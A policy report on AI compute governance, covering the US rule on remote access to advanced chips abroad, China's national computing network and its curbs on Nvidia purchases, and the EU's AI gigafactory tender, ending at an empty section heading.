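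The test depended only on who received the chips. A Malaysian company that bought them for its own data center passed, and it could then rent them to a Chinese AI lab. BIS had long held that such a rental was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the export rules do not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. BIS reaffirmed the opinion in 2014. Few people then rented computers to train large AI models, so the opinion exempted much less activity from the export rules than it did ten years later.

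The Biden administration issued far broader controls in January 2025, in its last days in office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for close allies. It also created the first export control on the weights of the most capable unpublished models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS promised a replacement but left exporters unsure which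 of its older guidance still applied.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its controls on shipping chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, by having officials judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau are limited to half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer in China must also screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely. BIS therefore had a check on remote users of chips in China before it had one for chips in Malaysia. China also limits purchases of these chips.

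### Which rentals need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a license for the chips rather than declaring that renting them out is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad needs a license if they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from an embargoed country or Macau. If a data center takes on such a customer after it has the chips, its owner or operator must also get a license for the change of use. Wiley concludes that the 2009 opinion survives in a much narrower form.

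The embargoed group has more than 20 members, including Iran and North Korea, but China is the one with large AI companies. Hong Kong counts as part of China. As in 2023, a customer is classified by the location of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is a Chinese customer. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a middleman who rents the chips and sublets them.

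"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or a little over four standard racks of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Those racks draw roughly half a megawatt, about 0.04% of the power of the computers at Colossus 2.

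The chips a Chinese lab could rent while staying below the threshold would take more than ten years to complete the 10<sup>26</sup> calculations of a recent frontier run, assuming they ran at 40% of their rated speed, which would be good for a training run. The lab couldn't train a frontier model in any useful time, but it could still run experiments, adapt an existing model, or serve a finished one to many users.

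Several details make the threshold harder to evade:

- An operator must add together data centers that it has linked to share work and data as a single system.
- A server maker can't escape the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made machine, however small their share of its value.
- Exporters, data centers and foreign chip factories have to investigate who owns their customers.

BIS describes the recipient as "an entity" in one passage and as "companies" in another, so an operator with five Chinese tenants who each rent 200 chips would be wise to count all 1,000 chips together.

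The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or suggests a product, because BIS considers them less of a security threat. The license requirement applies only when chips leave the United States, or when they change hands or are put to a different use abroad, so it does not appear to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

### Five more countries

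A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data center's customers are. BIS cites a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion." The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without this license if the exporter reports the shipments. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The companies are still subject to the rule on Chinese tenants. For example, an American cloud company can install chips in a Johor building without a license, but it needs one to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese lab.

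The rule also makes it harder for designers from restricted countries to claim that their advanced chips aren't meant for AI data centers in order to have them made at foreign factories. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the export classification for model weights. The United States has thus tightened its control over chip rental while dropping a control on model weights that never came into use.

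### What started at once and what starts later

News reports disagreed about the deadlines. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licenses, and that the affected data centers were in countries under arms embargoes. The text of the rule instead covers data centers anywhere that serve companies from those countries, and it gives the 90 days only to data centers that were already serving them before the rule was published.

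| Activity | Who needs the license | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Sending chips to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the threshold | The exporter or reseller | November 19, 2026 |
| Sending chips to the five countries | The exporter or reseller | November 19, 2026 |
| Starting a new rental above the threshold | The data center's owner or operator | November 19, 2026 |
| Continuing a rental above the threshold that began earlier | The data center's owner or operator | February 17, 2027 |

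Some shipments already on their way get a 30-day grace period. BIS issued an "interim final rule," which let it act before taking comments, and set a comment deadline of January 19, 2027.

For the older rentals, the stated penalty is that a data center without a license will "face future export restrictions." BIS has little choice but to threaten to restrict future chip deliveries, since it can't easily take back chips that are already running in another country.

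### A Malaysian data center with a Chinese tenant

A hypothetical Malaysian company owns a data center in Johor with 10,000 H200s. Since June 2026 it has rented 2,000 of them to a Beijing company that is training a language model. The rented chips add up to about 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the threshold.

The Malaysian company can continue until February 17, 2027 while it applies for a license. BIS says it will consider applications case by case, so it could approve this one. Otherwise the company can cut the tenant back to about 750 chips or end the contract. If it ignores the rule, the chips will keep working, but the company may be unable to replace them when they wear out.

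In December the company orders 5,000 more chips for a Malaysian bank. The supplier needs a license for these immediately, because Malaysia is one of the five countries. It also has to ask about the tenant from Beijing, since the rule's test is whether the data center serves Chinese companies above the threshold, regardless of whom these chips will serve. One large Chinese tenant can therefore complicate every later order for the building, including the bank's. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computers that serve such customers separate from the rest.

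Suppose the tenant were a Singapore start-up that passed the computing power on to the company in Beijing. The owner would still need a license if it knew this, and it could not safely ignore the warning signs if the start-up had no products or staff but was renting 2,000 chips.

If the Beijing company used all 2,000 chips to recommend videos, the exemption should apply and the owner would need no license for the rental, but the bank's chips would still need one. If an American cloud company owned the building, the position would reverse. The bank's chips could arrive without a license for Malaysia, but only if the cloud company first dealt with the language model.

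### What it may cost Chinese labs and cloud companies

Chinese labs may still be able to rent some chips abroad under the rule. BIS has not published how many licenses it expects to grant. On paper, it will now consider case by case whether to let a Chinese company in Malaysia rent Nvidia's newest chips, while it still normally refuses to let those chips be shipped to China. A lab that loses its rentals could also apply to import H200s, use Chinese chips, or split its work among several unconnected providers. Splitting the work suits small experiments and answering users' questions much better than a large training run.

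For cloud companies, the burden depends heavily on nationality. A Malaysian operator has to wait for a license for every advanced chip, while an American competitor in Malaysia only needs its supplier to file reports. Some customers will probably move to the American company. US officials may like that, since an American company is easier to supervise, but a Southeast Asian government that wants its own AI industry may see a security rule that also protects American business. Radar Digital's *US restricts remote access to AI chips and data centers* (2026) also describes the measure as putting pressure on Asian data centers.

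Morrison Foerster says that in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies used remotely. Data center operators that relied on the 2009 opinion may also worry that officials will treat old contracts as violations.

### Doubts about enforcement

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of smuggled chips, but no chips are shipped when a data center changes tenants. BIS has to learn about the change from the operator, the tenant, a competitor or an informant, and the operator and tenant may stand to lose millions of dollars if it finds out.

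Ownership is also easy to disguise. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, and Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China. These suspicions have not been confirmed. But if investigators can't quickly establish what happened to physical chips sold to one very large buyer, they will struggle to trace thousands of rental contracts through resellers.

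The recommender exemption is hard to enforce because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model within a day. ByteDance, for example, runs both very large recommender systems and AI chatbots. An inspector on site would see the same machines either way. To tell the difference, the operator would have to monitor the customer's work, which the customer may not allow and which confidential computing is meant to prevent.

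The rule is also odd because the agency that enforces it did not write it. The official announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." That doesn't make the rule bad, but the people who have to interpret it for exporters may be less sure than usual what its drafters meant.

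Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about the choice of countries as well as about capacity and cost. If the five countries become difficult, a determined buyer can try another. BIS has partly anticipated this. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or blacklisting the companies involved. Such threats could work on governments that want American chips, but they could also push those governments toward Chinese suppliers, which Washington's agreements in the Gulf were supposed to prevent.

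### Bills in Congress and chips that prove where they are

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would go further by adding remote access to the export control law. BIS could then regulate rentals directly, without having to tie a license to the export or transfer of a chip. That would give the policy a firmer legal basis and might also close the gap for rentals inside the United States, but it would not help officials identify who is behind a shell company.

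Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. In the usual proposal, a trusted server in Singapore sends a random number to a chip in Johor, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. If the reply arrives within five milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometers away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. The Chinese mainland is more than twice that far from Johor. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

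Such checks would cost far less than sending inspectors to count machines, and Nvidia has already built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. But a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could have a small device in Johor respond in place of the chip while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. A chip that stops responding might be in China or just broken. Buyers may also distrust a product that reports to a foreign company, even if it only reveals its rough position.

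For the five countries, location checks look like a good substitute for some of the paperwork. BIS is worried that chips sent to Malaysia will end up in China, and regular proof that they are still in Malaysia addresses that concern better than a promise on a form. BIS could issue licenses faster to operators who accept the checks, or not require a license from them at all.

Location checks do almost nothing to control rental. In the Johor example, every chip would pass every check while the company in Beijing trained its model. To control rental, officials need to know who the customer is, and perhaps what the chips are doing, which requires identity checks, payment records and logs. A government that adopted location checks in place of the tenant rule would make smuggling harder but leave renting chips as the obvious alternative.

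### Is computing power the right thing to count?

All these measures assume that limiting a rival's computing power limits what its AI can do. One criticism is that governments control compute mainly because they can count it. They have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, so they use the number of chips instead.

The history of the controls supports part of this, since Nvidia has twice designed useful chips that fell within BIS's limits. The 2022 rule depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections and about the same calculating power. BIS dropped that test in 2023 and concentrated on calculations per second. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far fewer calculations per second than its best chip of the time but has faster memory, which suits it to running trained models. The January 2026 policy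 limits both calculation and memory speed, an implicit admission that one limit was not enough.

The recommender exemption also shows that BIS evidently doesn't believe computing power is dangerous in itself. Renting out 100 million TPP to recommend shoes requires no license, while renting out 13 million to train a language model does. BIS uses the count to decide which customers to examine more closely, which is much easier to defend than treating computing power itself as the danger.

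A fixed threshold also gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the rental that would need more than ten years to complete today's frontier training run began two years from now, it could match the result in about 14 months at the slowest published rate of improvement, threefold a year. At the fastest, sixtyfold a year, it would take about a day. Frontier models would have improved by then, but a model that can help with cyberattacks today will still be able to do so in 2028.

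Compute still matters, even as algorithms become more efficient. Besides its final training run, a lab needs chips to test new ideas, including those that make algorithms more efficient, and to serve customers whose fees pay for the next model. A competitor with ten times as many chips can adopt the same efficiency gains and keep its lead. If clever programming were an adequate replacement for chips, Chinese labs would have little reason to accept the legal risk and delay of renting them in Malaysia.

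Chinese labs have nevertheless released strong models throughout four years of controls, partly because they could rent chips abroad. Their success is therefore not a fair test of what they could do without foreign chips. The most defensible claim for the rule is that it could slow them down. It is much less likely to keep any particular ability from them permanently, especially since they can copy an ability by distillation, which takes far less compute than discovering it.

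If the aim is to buy time, the 12 million threshold will need regular revision. Better algorithms would justify lowering it, but chips are also getting faster, and within a few years a single rack could exceed the threshold. Unless the threshold were raised, BIS would then be reviewing the rentals of quite small businesses. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the way operators must add up linked sites as key issues for companies to raise before the comment period closes.

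## China's state computing network and foreign chips

American export rules are only part of the reason Chinese AI companies have so few of Nvidia's best chips. Since 2025, Chinese officials have also discouraged, delayed or forbidden many purchases, including some that Washington had approved. Over the same period, they have been expanding a national network of data centers, which they want to run mostly on Chinese chips.

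### East Data, West Computing

Most of China's internet companies and their customers are in the east, while much of its cheap land, wind and sunshine is in the west. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan to process more of the east's data in western data centers. It designated eight hubs, four of which serve large urban regions: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou.

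Remote sites suit work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training a model. Inner Mongolia can also handle work that needs a faster response, because a signal from there reaches Beijing within 5 milliseconds, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Renewable electricity there costs about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and outside air can cool the machines for nearly ten months of the year.

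The plan has since grown into a project to connect the hubs. In April 2026 China's leaders made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Officials want people to use computing power as easily as they switch on a light, though *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (Zhang, 2026) describes this as an effort that will take decades. So far, more than 70 data links connect the main hubs with other regions, and more than 200 providers sell computing power to some 10,000 businesses through a national platform. Central guidelines issued in the autumn again listed the network as a priority, according to *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (People's Daily, 2026).

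A shared platform can send a customer's job to whichever site has room, but it can't easily turn scattered sites into one big training cluster, because the chips have to work in sync. Moving a job can also be difficult, because a program written for Nvidia's chips needs changes to run on Huawei's.

The network also helps the state see better who has computing power. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the industry ministry now monitors computing power across the country. American officials have no comparable system and, under the November rental rule, depend heavily on what data center operators tell them.

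### Who pays, and how much capacity sits idle

State money has gone into most Chinese data centers. Reuters reviewed government tenders and found more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data center projects since 2021 (*China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). State-owned companies also build sites. China Mobile, for example, is developing gigawatt-scale parks. Private companies pay for much of the rest. Twenty of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up in Inner Mongolia, with a combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan (nearly $30 billion).

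In June 2026, Chinese officials were drafting a five-year plan to spend about $295 billion on a national AI data center network using 80% domestic technology, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). A frontier campus typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so that budget would buy almost ten gigawatts, about as much as SB Energy alone plans in Ohio. It could buy more, since Chinese construction and chips may cost less.

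According to Xinhua, China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% from a year earlier. One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Chinese statistics on AI computing normally count 16-bit operations, and on that basis the total equals the capacity of about 2.2 million Nvidia H200 chips.

This figure adds up the rated speed of all installed chips, whether or not they are in use. Local governments built many data centers before they had customers, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many ran at only 20% to 30% of capacity. Demand has grown a great deal since then, and the national platform should help owners sell spare capacity, but Xinhua's account gives no current utilization rate. A country can have idle data centers and a shortage of AI chips at the same time, because small sites with old chips are of little use for training frontier models.

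### The cybersecurity review

China's main legal tool for examining foreign computing equipment is the cybersecurity review. The Cybersecurity Law requires one when an operator of critical information infrastructure buys a network product or service that may affect national security. These operators are mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). A private AI lab does not automatically count as such an operator.

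The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Review Measures (2021)* (2021), in force since February 2022, set out the procedure. They cover servers, high-performance computers and cloud services, among other things. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the reviews together with a dozen other bodies, including the ministries for state security, industry and commerce. A review goes as follows:

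1. Before buying, the operator judges whether the product could endanger national security. If so, it submits the contract and its own analysis of the risk.
2. The review office has 10 working days to decide whether to open a review.
3. It then has 30 working days to reach a preliminary finding, or 45 in a complex case.
4. The other bodies have 15 working days to comment. If they all agree, the operator gets a decision.
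5. If they disagree, a special review begins. It should generally take no more than 90 working days, but officials can extend it.

An ordinary review should take up to 55 working days, or 11 weeks. A complex and disputed one could take 160 working days, about seven and a half months, before any extension. Time spent waiting for additional documents that officials request does not count toward these limits. According to White & Case's *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022* (2022), it is unclear whether a company can appeal against the result. Officials can also start a review without a buyer's filing if the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission approves.

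Reviewers must consider whether a foreign supplier, or someone acting through it, could take control of critical infrastructure or steal data, and whether supplies might stop for "political, diplomatic, trade or other factors." Nvidia's chips do badly on the second test, however well designed, because the US government can halt sales and has done so repeatedly. The operator must also get the supplier to promise not to cut off products or support without a good reason. Nvidia could sign such a promise, but only the US government could ensure it was kept.

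Since January 2026, operators have faced fines of one to ten times the purchase price for using a product that failed or skipped a required review, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). For servers bought for 100 million yuan (about $14 million), the fine could reach a billion yuan.

The best-known case involved Micron, an American maker of memory chips. The CAC opened a review on March 31, 2023 with a notice covering all the products Micron sold in China, and DigiChina's *Targeting U.S. Chip Firm Micron, China's Cybersecurity Reviews Continue to Evolve* (2023) raised the question of whether reviews would now target whole companies instead of particular products. Micron failed the review 51 days later, and the CAC told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from it. The US Commerce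 Department replied that the claims had "no basis in fact," according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). The review also made many Chinese companies not covered by the ban wary of Micron.

### The H20 summons

On July 31, 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, the chip it had designed to stay within American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal protections. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales to China in April and allowed them again about two weeks before the summons (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

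The CAC gave two grounds for concern in its statement, which Geopolitechs translated. American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry location tracking, and unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and disabling them remotely was already mature. Both points concern what Nvidia could build or might have to build, and the CAC gave no example of an H20 being tracked or switched off.

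Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or let anyone access or control them remotely. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch, since a secret entrance works for anyone who finds it. The post cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found flaws in it. The post also distinguished a hardware kill switch from optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

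This is a good argument against building a backdoor, but it can't prove that a particular chip has none. A customer has no practical way to check every part of a processor with tens of billions of transistors and secret firmware. Nvidia also can't promise what a future American law will require. The Chip Security Act, the location-checking bill then before Congress, gave Chinese officials a real reason to ask about backdoors, even if they had no evidence of one in the H20.

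The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law and did not open a formal cybersecurity review. Geopolitechs calculated that the CAC could have fined Nvidia at most 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, under the laws it cited. The larger threat was a repeat of the Micron case.

Officials then discouraged purchases without announcing a review. In August they sent companies notices advising against the H20, most strongly for government or national security work, according to a Bloomberg report in Gulf Times, *China urges firms to avoid Nvidia H20 chips after Trump resumes sales* (2025). In September the CAC told companies including Alibaba to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Several of the companies had expected to buy tens of thousands of the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The order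 came days after China accused Nvidia of breaking Chinese antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, 2025).

### The order on state-funded data centers

In November 2025 two sources told Reuters that the government had ordered new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

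The order looks more like a condition of funding than a security review. Operators did not have to file an analysis, and there was no way for a foreign chip to be approved. The order also applied much more widely than the rules on critical infrastructure, since it could cover a private company that had accepted a local grant. One such company had planned to use Nvidia chips at a site in the northwest, but the project stopped before construction began.

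The sources did not know which agency had issued the order or whether it covered the whole country. The 2026 draft plan's target of 80% homegrown technology suggests that officials may allow some foreign equipment.

### Rationing the H200

The H200 is much more powerful than the H20. In December 2025 Trump agreed to allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 about ten companies had American licenses. But each purchase also needed approval from China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and for months almost none received it, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In mid-July, Li (2026) still described deliveries as negligible in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

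Chinese officials were by then considering an exception that would let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy up to 200,000 H200s, less than half of what companies had asked for, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to work toward self-sufficiency.

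The first sizable shipments of Nvidia H200 chips reached China in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, though the United States had cleared them to buy up to 100,000 each. *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, reports that Chinese officials wanted the rest kept outside the mainland to help domestic chipmakers and told companies they could send them to Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware adds that Hong Kong lacks the power to run them. With their servers, 100,000 H200s would draw well over 100 megawatts.

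If all of the roughly ten licensed companies had similar allowances, the two August deliveries were about 2% of what Washington had approved. They added less than 1% to China's AI computing capacity. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H200s would take almost ten months to complete a recent frontier training run, while 100,000 could do it in about a month.

### Fear of remote control, or help for Chinese chipmakers?

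Chinese officials have reason to worry that foreign chips could be controlled remotely. American politicians have openly proposed putting tracking into exported chips, and some American officials want to restrict Chinese equipment in American data centers for much the same reason. The national computing network may add to the danger, because a hidden flaw in one widely used chip could affect many connected sites. The early warnings also fit a security motive. Ten days before the summons, the Ministry of State Security recommended sensible, limited precautions, advising people in key confidential positions to consider Chinese chips, check logs and watch for unusual network traffic.

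Later measures are harder to explain this way. By August 2026, the NDRC, whose main job is economic planning, was deciding on each H200 purchase. A backdoor in chips located in Hong Kong would be less able to disrupt mainland infrastructure, but it could still expose a company's models and data. Officials also relaxed their position when labs ran short of training chips, although nothing had made American hardware safer. A reviewer can reasonably accept more risk when the need is greater, and the review rules call for balancing security against the use of advanced technology. Still, limiting the number of chips does little to protect the companies that receive them.

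National pride may also have played a part. Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry stepped up their campaign against the H20 after US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made remarks they found "insulting." Lutnick had said the United States wanted China to keep using its fourth-best chip.

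The security and industrial motives overlap most in the fear of losing access to American chips. If supplies could stop at any time, China needs its own chipmakers, and they need customers while their products are still worse than Nvidia's. Forcing state-funded data centers to buy Chinese chips provides those customers. An official could therefore support the policy on security grounds without believing that the H20 had a backdoor.

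On the evidence so far, security concerns explain the strict treatment of government systems fairly well, but industrial policy better explains the pressure on private companies and the limits on H200s. A published technical finding about an Nvidia chip would make the security case much stronger. Without one, companies can't fix the alleged fault or show that it doesn't exist, which suits a government that would prefer them to buy from Huawei.

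### The cost to Chinese labs

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had to delay its R2 model in 2025 after having trouble training it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechRadar's *China could move away from Nvidia AI chip quicker than expected*. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance were reluctant to switch completely to Chinese chips because Nvidia's performed better. Part of the difficulty is that engineers have spent years writing and debugging software for Nvidia's chips, so a Chinese chip with a similar rated speed may still do less useful work at first.

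About eight months passed between Trump's decision on the H200 and the first sizable deliveries, and Chinese officials caused much of that delay. Nvidia was reportedly holding around 500,000 H200s in August, most of them built for Chinese customers. How far the delay set back any particular model is hard to say, because labs could also rent chips abroad, buy smuggled ones or use their existing stock.

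Chinese chipmakers have gained a lot from the restrictions. Nvidia says its share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% in 2022 to zero. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* argues that American policy spurred Chinese investment and innovation.

China's AI computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026. Nvidia officially sold very little to the country in that period, so Chinese chips probably supplied much of the growth, though smuggled chips and H20s bought earlier must account for some of it.

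Chinese chips still lagged behind foreign ones for training the largest models. In the summer of 2026, companies asked for more than 400,000 H200s, equal to about 18% of China's total AI computing capacity in June, even though the H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip. Production is one limit on Chinese chips, because American sanctions keep SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, from buying some of the equipment it needs to make more advanced ones. A ban on foreign chips can therefore create more demand than domestic factories can meet.

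Weaker chips are less of a handicap for running finished models than for training new ones. Xinhua reports that Chinese models led in use for 15 weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives mostly overseas customers access to many companies' models. This is limited evidence of how well Chinese chips perform, since anyone can run an openly published Chinese model on Nvidia hardware in another country.

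The shortage of top-end chips had worsened by November. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was imposing a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners abroad, and that the black-market price of a rack of its B300 chips had reached $2.8 million. Buyers would have little reason to pay that much, and risk losing the hardware, if Huawei could sell them an adequate replacement.

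## The European Union's AI gigafactories

China is trying to replace American chips, but the European Union plans to fill its largest new data centers with them and keep control of nearly everything else. In July 2026 it opened bidding for seven of these sites, which it calls AI gigafactories, at a total cost of about €30 billion ($34 billion). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated those figures in November, but by early December nobody had won a contract.

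### What a gigafactory is

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, sets out the rules for bidders in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). It already supports 19 smaller "AI factories" in 16 countries. A gigafactory must have at least three to four times the computing capacity of the most powerful of these, JUPITER in Germany.

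The tender measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and offers contracts in two sizes:

| | Medium site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum capacity, first phase | 25,000 H100s | 40,000 H100s |
| Minimum capacity, full size | 75,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
| Minimum power for computing, full size | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
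| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

Some news reports said every site would have at least 100,000 cutting-edge chips. That figure is too high for the medium sites, and newer chips each count as much more than one H100. EuroHPC JU rates a chip in Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack at 7.26 H100s, so fewer than 14,000 of these chips, in about 190 racks, would meet the minimum for a large site at full size.

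The seven sites together need at least 930 megawatts for their computers, less than Colossus 2 has. Builders can make the sites larger, but they get no extra EU money for it.

### How the money works

The legal basis is Regulation 2026/150, which amended EuroHPC JU's founding law in January 2026. It let the EU either help pay for the computers or commit to buying computing time once they were running. The July tender uses only the second method (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories*, 2026). A consortium of companies raises the money and has up to 18 months after signing to open the first phase. The EU and the host country then pay for a share of the computing time over five years and pass it on to researchers, small companies and public agencies.

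The €30 billion consists of €5 billion from the EU, at least as much from member states, and a hoped-for €20 billion from private investors. Only €1 billion of the EU's part is firm. The other €4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which EU institutions are still negotiating.

The EU's purchases also can't exceed 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. A large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment to receive the full €1 billion, and a medium one about €2.9 billion to receive its €500 million. Together, the seven sites would have to spend about €29 billion on equipment, leaving almost nothing for buildings out of the headline €30 billion. Either the sites will cost more than that, or they won't collect all the public money.

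### Choosing the winners

A bid is eligible only if the country that would host the site has promised in writing to pay its share. A government can therefore keep a gigafactory off its territory by not offering money, but it can't pick the company. EuroHPC JU told governments that they would have no role in evaluating bids and should not discuss the content of a bid with any consortium. Independent experts and a financial institution assess the bids, and EuroHPC JU's governing board makes the awards.

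Half of the final score depends on the quality of the proposal, a quarter on its scale and services, and a quarter on price. The criterion for European added value, which includes strategic autonomy, is worth 6% of the total, and supply-chain security is worth 1.6%. Other criteria also concern security, and a bid that falls below the minimum on any of them fails outright.

Once a bid is above the minimums, giving up autonomy lowers its score fairly little. A bidder that barely passed the autonomy criterion would lose 2.5 points out of 100 compared with a perfect mark. The cheapest bidder would lose the same amount by raising its price 11%. A consortium that could save more than that by using fewer European products would have a reason to do so.

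### Repeated delays

The Commission announced the plan in February 2025, and an informal call for interest drew 77 proposals, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU expected to open the formal tender no earlier than February 2026, and opened it on July 30. Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain backed plans for the largest sites (Haeck, 2026, *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*).

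Bids were originally due on November 12. In October, three weeks before that deadline, the Commission had received none and moved the date to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often file large bids at the last moment, so the lack of bids was weak evidence that nobody was interested. In November, EuroHPC JU gave bidders for the medium sites until February 4, 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) then reported another extension, to December 30, which presumably applies to the large sites.

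The Commission still expects to make awards in early 2027. If the winners signed in April and took the full 18 months, the first computers would start running in October 2028, a few months after the Commission's target of mid-2028. Stargate UAE was announced three months after the gigafactories, and G42 has already finished buildings there for 200 megawatts.

One known bidder is a group of five companies (Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton) that wants to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). At least one site in such a network must reach 75,000 H100 equivalents by itself. The plan spreads the risk across four countries, but it also depends on each of them making its own financial commitment.

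### Who may take part

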